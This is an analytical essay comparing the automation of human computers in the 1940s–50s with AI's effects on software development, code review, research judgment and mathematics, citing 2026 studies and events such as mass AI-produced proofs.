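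These are the combined effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Developers tell Demirer that they can do a day's work in minutes, according to MIT Sloan, and that may well be true of the part of the work they have in mind.

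Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to later stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing and launching. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort of turning it into software. If code and human effort have equal weight, which is only an assumption, one stage works like this:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−⅓)

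When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only the code raises it to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The ENIAC's designers made a similar point about faster arithmetic in 1945.

Demand may be a further limit. Developers have released more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to discover them. Either way, counting new apps would be as misleading as counting volumes of printed tables in the 1950s.

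The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they began a busy project. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring both members of each pair to be active on the adoption date. They finished the paper in May 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

### What happened to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they each completed, and to do so within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

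Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's change with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while those coworkers go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36, an increase of about 36%.

Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. It barely changed when the company announced the goal, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept growing as the developer used it more. Each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat.

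A doubling of pull requests doesn't contradict the 30% rise in releases, because He and colleagues did not measure releases. The company they studied was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools.

These results only partly support the comparison with human computers. Review became the slow step, as set-up had on the ENIAC, but the company then gave much of the reviewing to machines as well. The flat reversal rate suggests that this did no obvious harm in the short run, but it is weaker evidence about design faults that take years to cause trouble.

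Review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight points lower, but this gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI probably explains only part of the difference between them and everyone else.

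Google DeepMind has reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The laboratory also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. However, the 88% is a share of changes rather than hours, so a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts as much as one that an engineer half wrote. The human work could therefore shrink a great deal while the percentage stayed the same.

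In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This could be consistent with the October report if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu was counting gains that the October measure missed. Neither report gives figures for human hours per change, which would help settle the question.

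### Machines that plan the work

People still had to do the planning, programming and checking for the machines of the 1940s, whereas AI models already write and test programs. If AI models can also decide what to try and recognize a good result, the stages that people still do will not limit output for long.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to the work of de Prony's mathematicians, who decided what to calculate. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a model. An AI model or a human expert described an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent programmed it, ran it and reported the results. The same agent did the programming for everyone, so differences came from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the human baseline.

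Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how much computing time they needed. A model scores 2 if it takes 10 hours to reach a result that took the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, salary included. AI had therefore reached a cost crossover on these problems, a kind of work that earlier machines did not do at all.

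The problems were easier than much real research in that each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model on four problems, its result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This put the model at a disadvantage, since the experts had been able to see their scores, and four problems are too few to rule out chance. The best experts also repeated a run to see how much the result varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, which one leading model rarely did.

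None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so the test gives no reason to think people would have been more inventive.

The test also didn't require anyone to choose the problem. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. *rTaste* leaves a human baseline for a later study, so it is unclear how many researchers would have done better.

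Models have done much worse at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports no improvement since. Two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it.

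The human baseline is inflated, though, because researchers first discussed their disagreements in pairs, and the test kept only comparisons where they felt confident and their scores were far apart. Before the discussions, they had agreed just 53% of the time. The test also measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. That is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Developers may be able to train models not to do this, so the present gap is weak evidence that judging research will remain a human job.

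### Easier to instruct and quicker to spread

Changing problems on the original ENIAC took about a day, but people instruct AI models in ordinary language. The experiments described in words for TasteVal show that this removes most of the coding from set-up time, though people still have to decide what to ask for.

AI also reaches its users as software, whereas the Nautical Almanac Office waited more than twenty years for a full punched-card installation of its own. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% between mid-2025 and April 2026. By that measure, AI reached the workload crossover within 14 months of the first recorded use of an AI coding tool there. Aberdeen took between 7 and 14 years to reach the crossover after its first analyzer.

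But the company still needed ten months to double its output, even though it had enough tools. Its engineers had to learn how to use them, and gains were much larger in new code than in old code. He and colleagues note that the computers businesses bought between the 1970s and 1990s also raised productivity only when firms reorganized the work and taught people new skills. Firms can copy software quickly, but they still have to make these changes themselves.

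AI may speed up its own development. This has no real counterpart at Los Alamos or Aberdeen, because a punched-card machine did little to help anyone design a better one. Kavukcuoglu's remark and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggest that the effect has begun. How fast it grows depends on the measure. In TasteVal, the models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

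### Mathematics

Mathematics is the best test of the comparison, because mathematicians kept their work when machines took over the arithmetic. Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes in *Slow Maths* (2026) that within a few months mathematicians went from asking AI to check a calculation to asking it which calculation to do.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

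Many of the other results came out on 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000, so roughly one in eleven attempts succeeded. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That would pay for 9 to 90 hours of human work at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for their experts. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on many of these problems, so AI is now probably cheaper at finding such proofs, even counting its failures.

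The models also did more than search for counterexamples to existing conjectures. These made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite methods in the solutions to two problems with no obvious connection. As in TasteVal, at least some of the success came from combining known ideas in unexpected ways.

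In November, AI supplied the main ideas for a fast way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Suppose that the link between towns A and B has length 1, B and C 2, and A and C 3. The minimum spanning tree uses the first two links and has length 3. For decades, computer scientists had sought a method that involves no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but the best known method without random choices was very slightly slower.

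Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution on 23 November. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their account of how they found it. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the result. In de Prony's office, by contrast, mathematicians supplied the ideas and other people carried them out.

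### How long people will keep checking

Machines have already taken over part of the checking. Many of the new proofs come with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. Aaronson considers this a higher standard than journals normally require. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results had a complete certificate. Some of the results still needed checking, since the company withdrew three of the 372 and repaired 14 within four days.

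A Lean certificate has the same kind of limit as the relay check on Langley's Model V, which caught faulty digits but not a mistake in the program. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use AI agents on mathematics, lists 57,410 open problems and has so far stated 1,939 of them, about 3%, in Lean. For the rest, a person or a model still has to write the formal statement, and a mathematician may want to compare it with the original.

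People also want to understand a proof, and this can take much longer than finding it. The day after OpenAI's release, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the 372 proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on proving one of the conjectures for much of her career, found the published proof so badly written that she needed AI to make sense of it. In another post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) suggests that understanding the new proofs may take years, but he already assumes that a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it.

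Humans may therefore keep the job of understanding mathematics longer than the job of checking it, but partly because mathematicians value understanding for its own sake. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that people who understood the new ideas could find many new uses for them, but adds that people could leave this to AI too if they were content to. AI already helps with exposition. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the minimum-spanning-tree paper, credits two models with helping to write it and comes with Lean files for its main results. Khanna, Putterman and Song did their own simplifying, but such work may soon need less human effort.

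Human checking is therefore likely to be a brief stage wherever a computer can test the answer easily. It should last longer where experts cannot say in advance what a good answer looks like, as with research proposals, or where someone has to take responsibility for the result. Even then, people may stop checking before machines are good at it. Overloaded reviewers who approve code without comment have almost stopped reviewing it, whether or not automated reviewers are any better. A fall in human checking is therefore an unreliable sign of what machines can do, just as a fall in Langley's payroll would have been.

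### What one occupation can say about another

A sceptic could object that the history of human computers cannot predict what will happen to programmers or mathematicians. Human computers did unusually uniform work, often for governments at war. The five organizations shared machines, sponsors and sometimes staff, so they are closer to one example than to five. Even telephone operators, who were also mostly young women, had fewer new jobs to move into than human computers did when their work was automated.

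The objection is right about timing. A forecaster who applied Aberdeen's delay of 7 to 14 years to AI could be badly wrong, as the spread of AI at the company that doubled its output shows. There is no obvious way to correct the figure, because faster distribution shortens the delay, while legal responsibility or a shortage of chips could lengthen it.

But the history can still help forecasters decide what to measure. Someone familiar with the ENIAC's set-up time would know to count releases as well as commits, and the increase in commits was six times the increase in releases. Someone who knew why printed tables disappeared would also ask how many people use the new apps. These measurements are useful even if programmers' jobs change in a different order from those of human computers.

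Mathematics shows why demand should be measured separately. As djbinder points out, a theorem needs to be proved only once, whereas every new gun needed a new firing table. If AI kept resolving the 100 most-discussed problems at the recent rate, it would finish the remaining 68 in about 13 months, though they are probably harder than the first 32. Mathematicians would then need new problems, and results may lose value as they become common. Aaronson writes that a recent AI-assisted theorem about quantum computing would have been among the best of 2025 in its field, yet he had to remind himself that it had happened.

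The five crossovers are an incomplete list for AI because human computers never faced a machine that chose which problems to work on or helped to build a better machine. Forecasters have to measure these two abilities separately, using evidence from AI itself.
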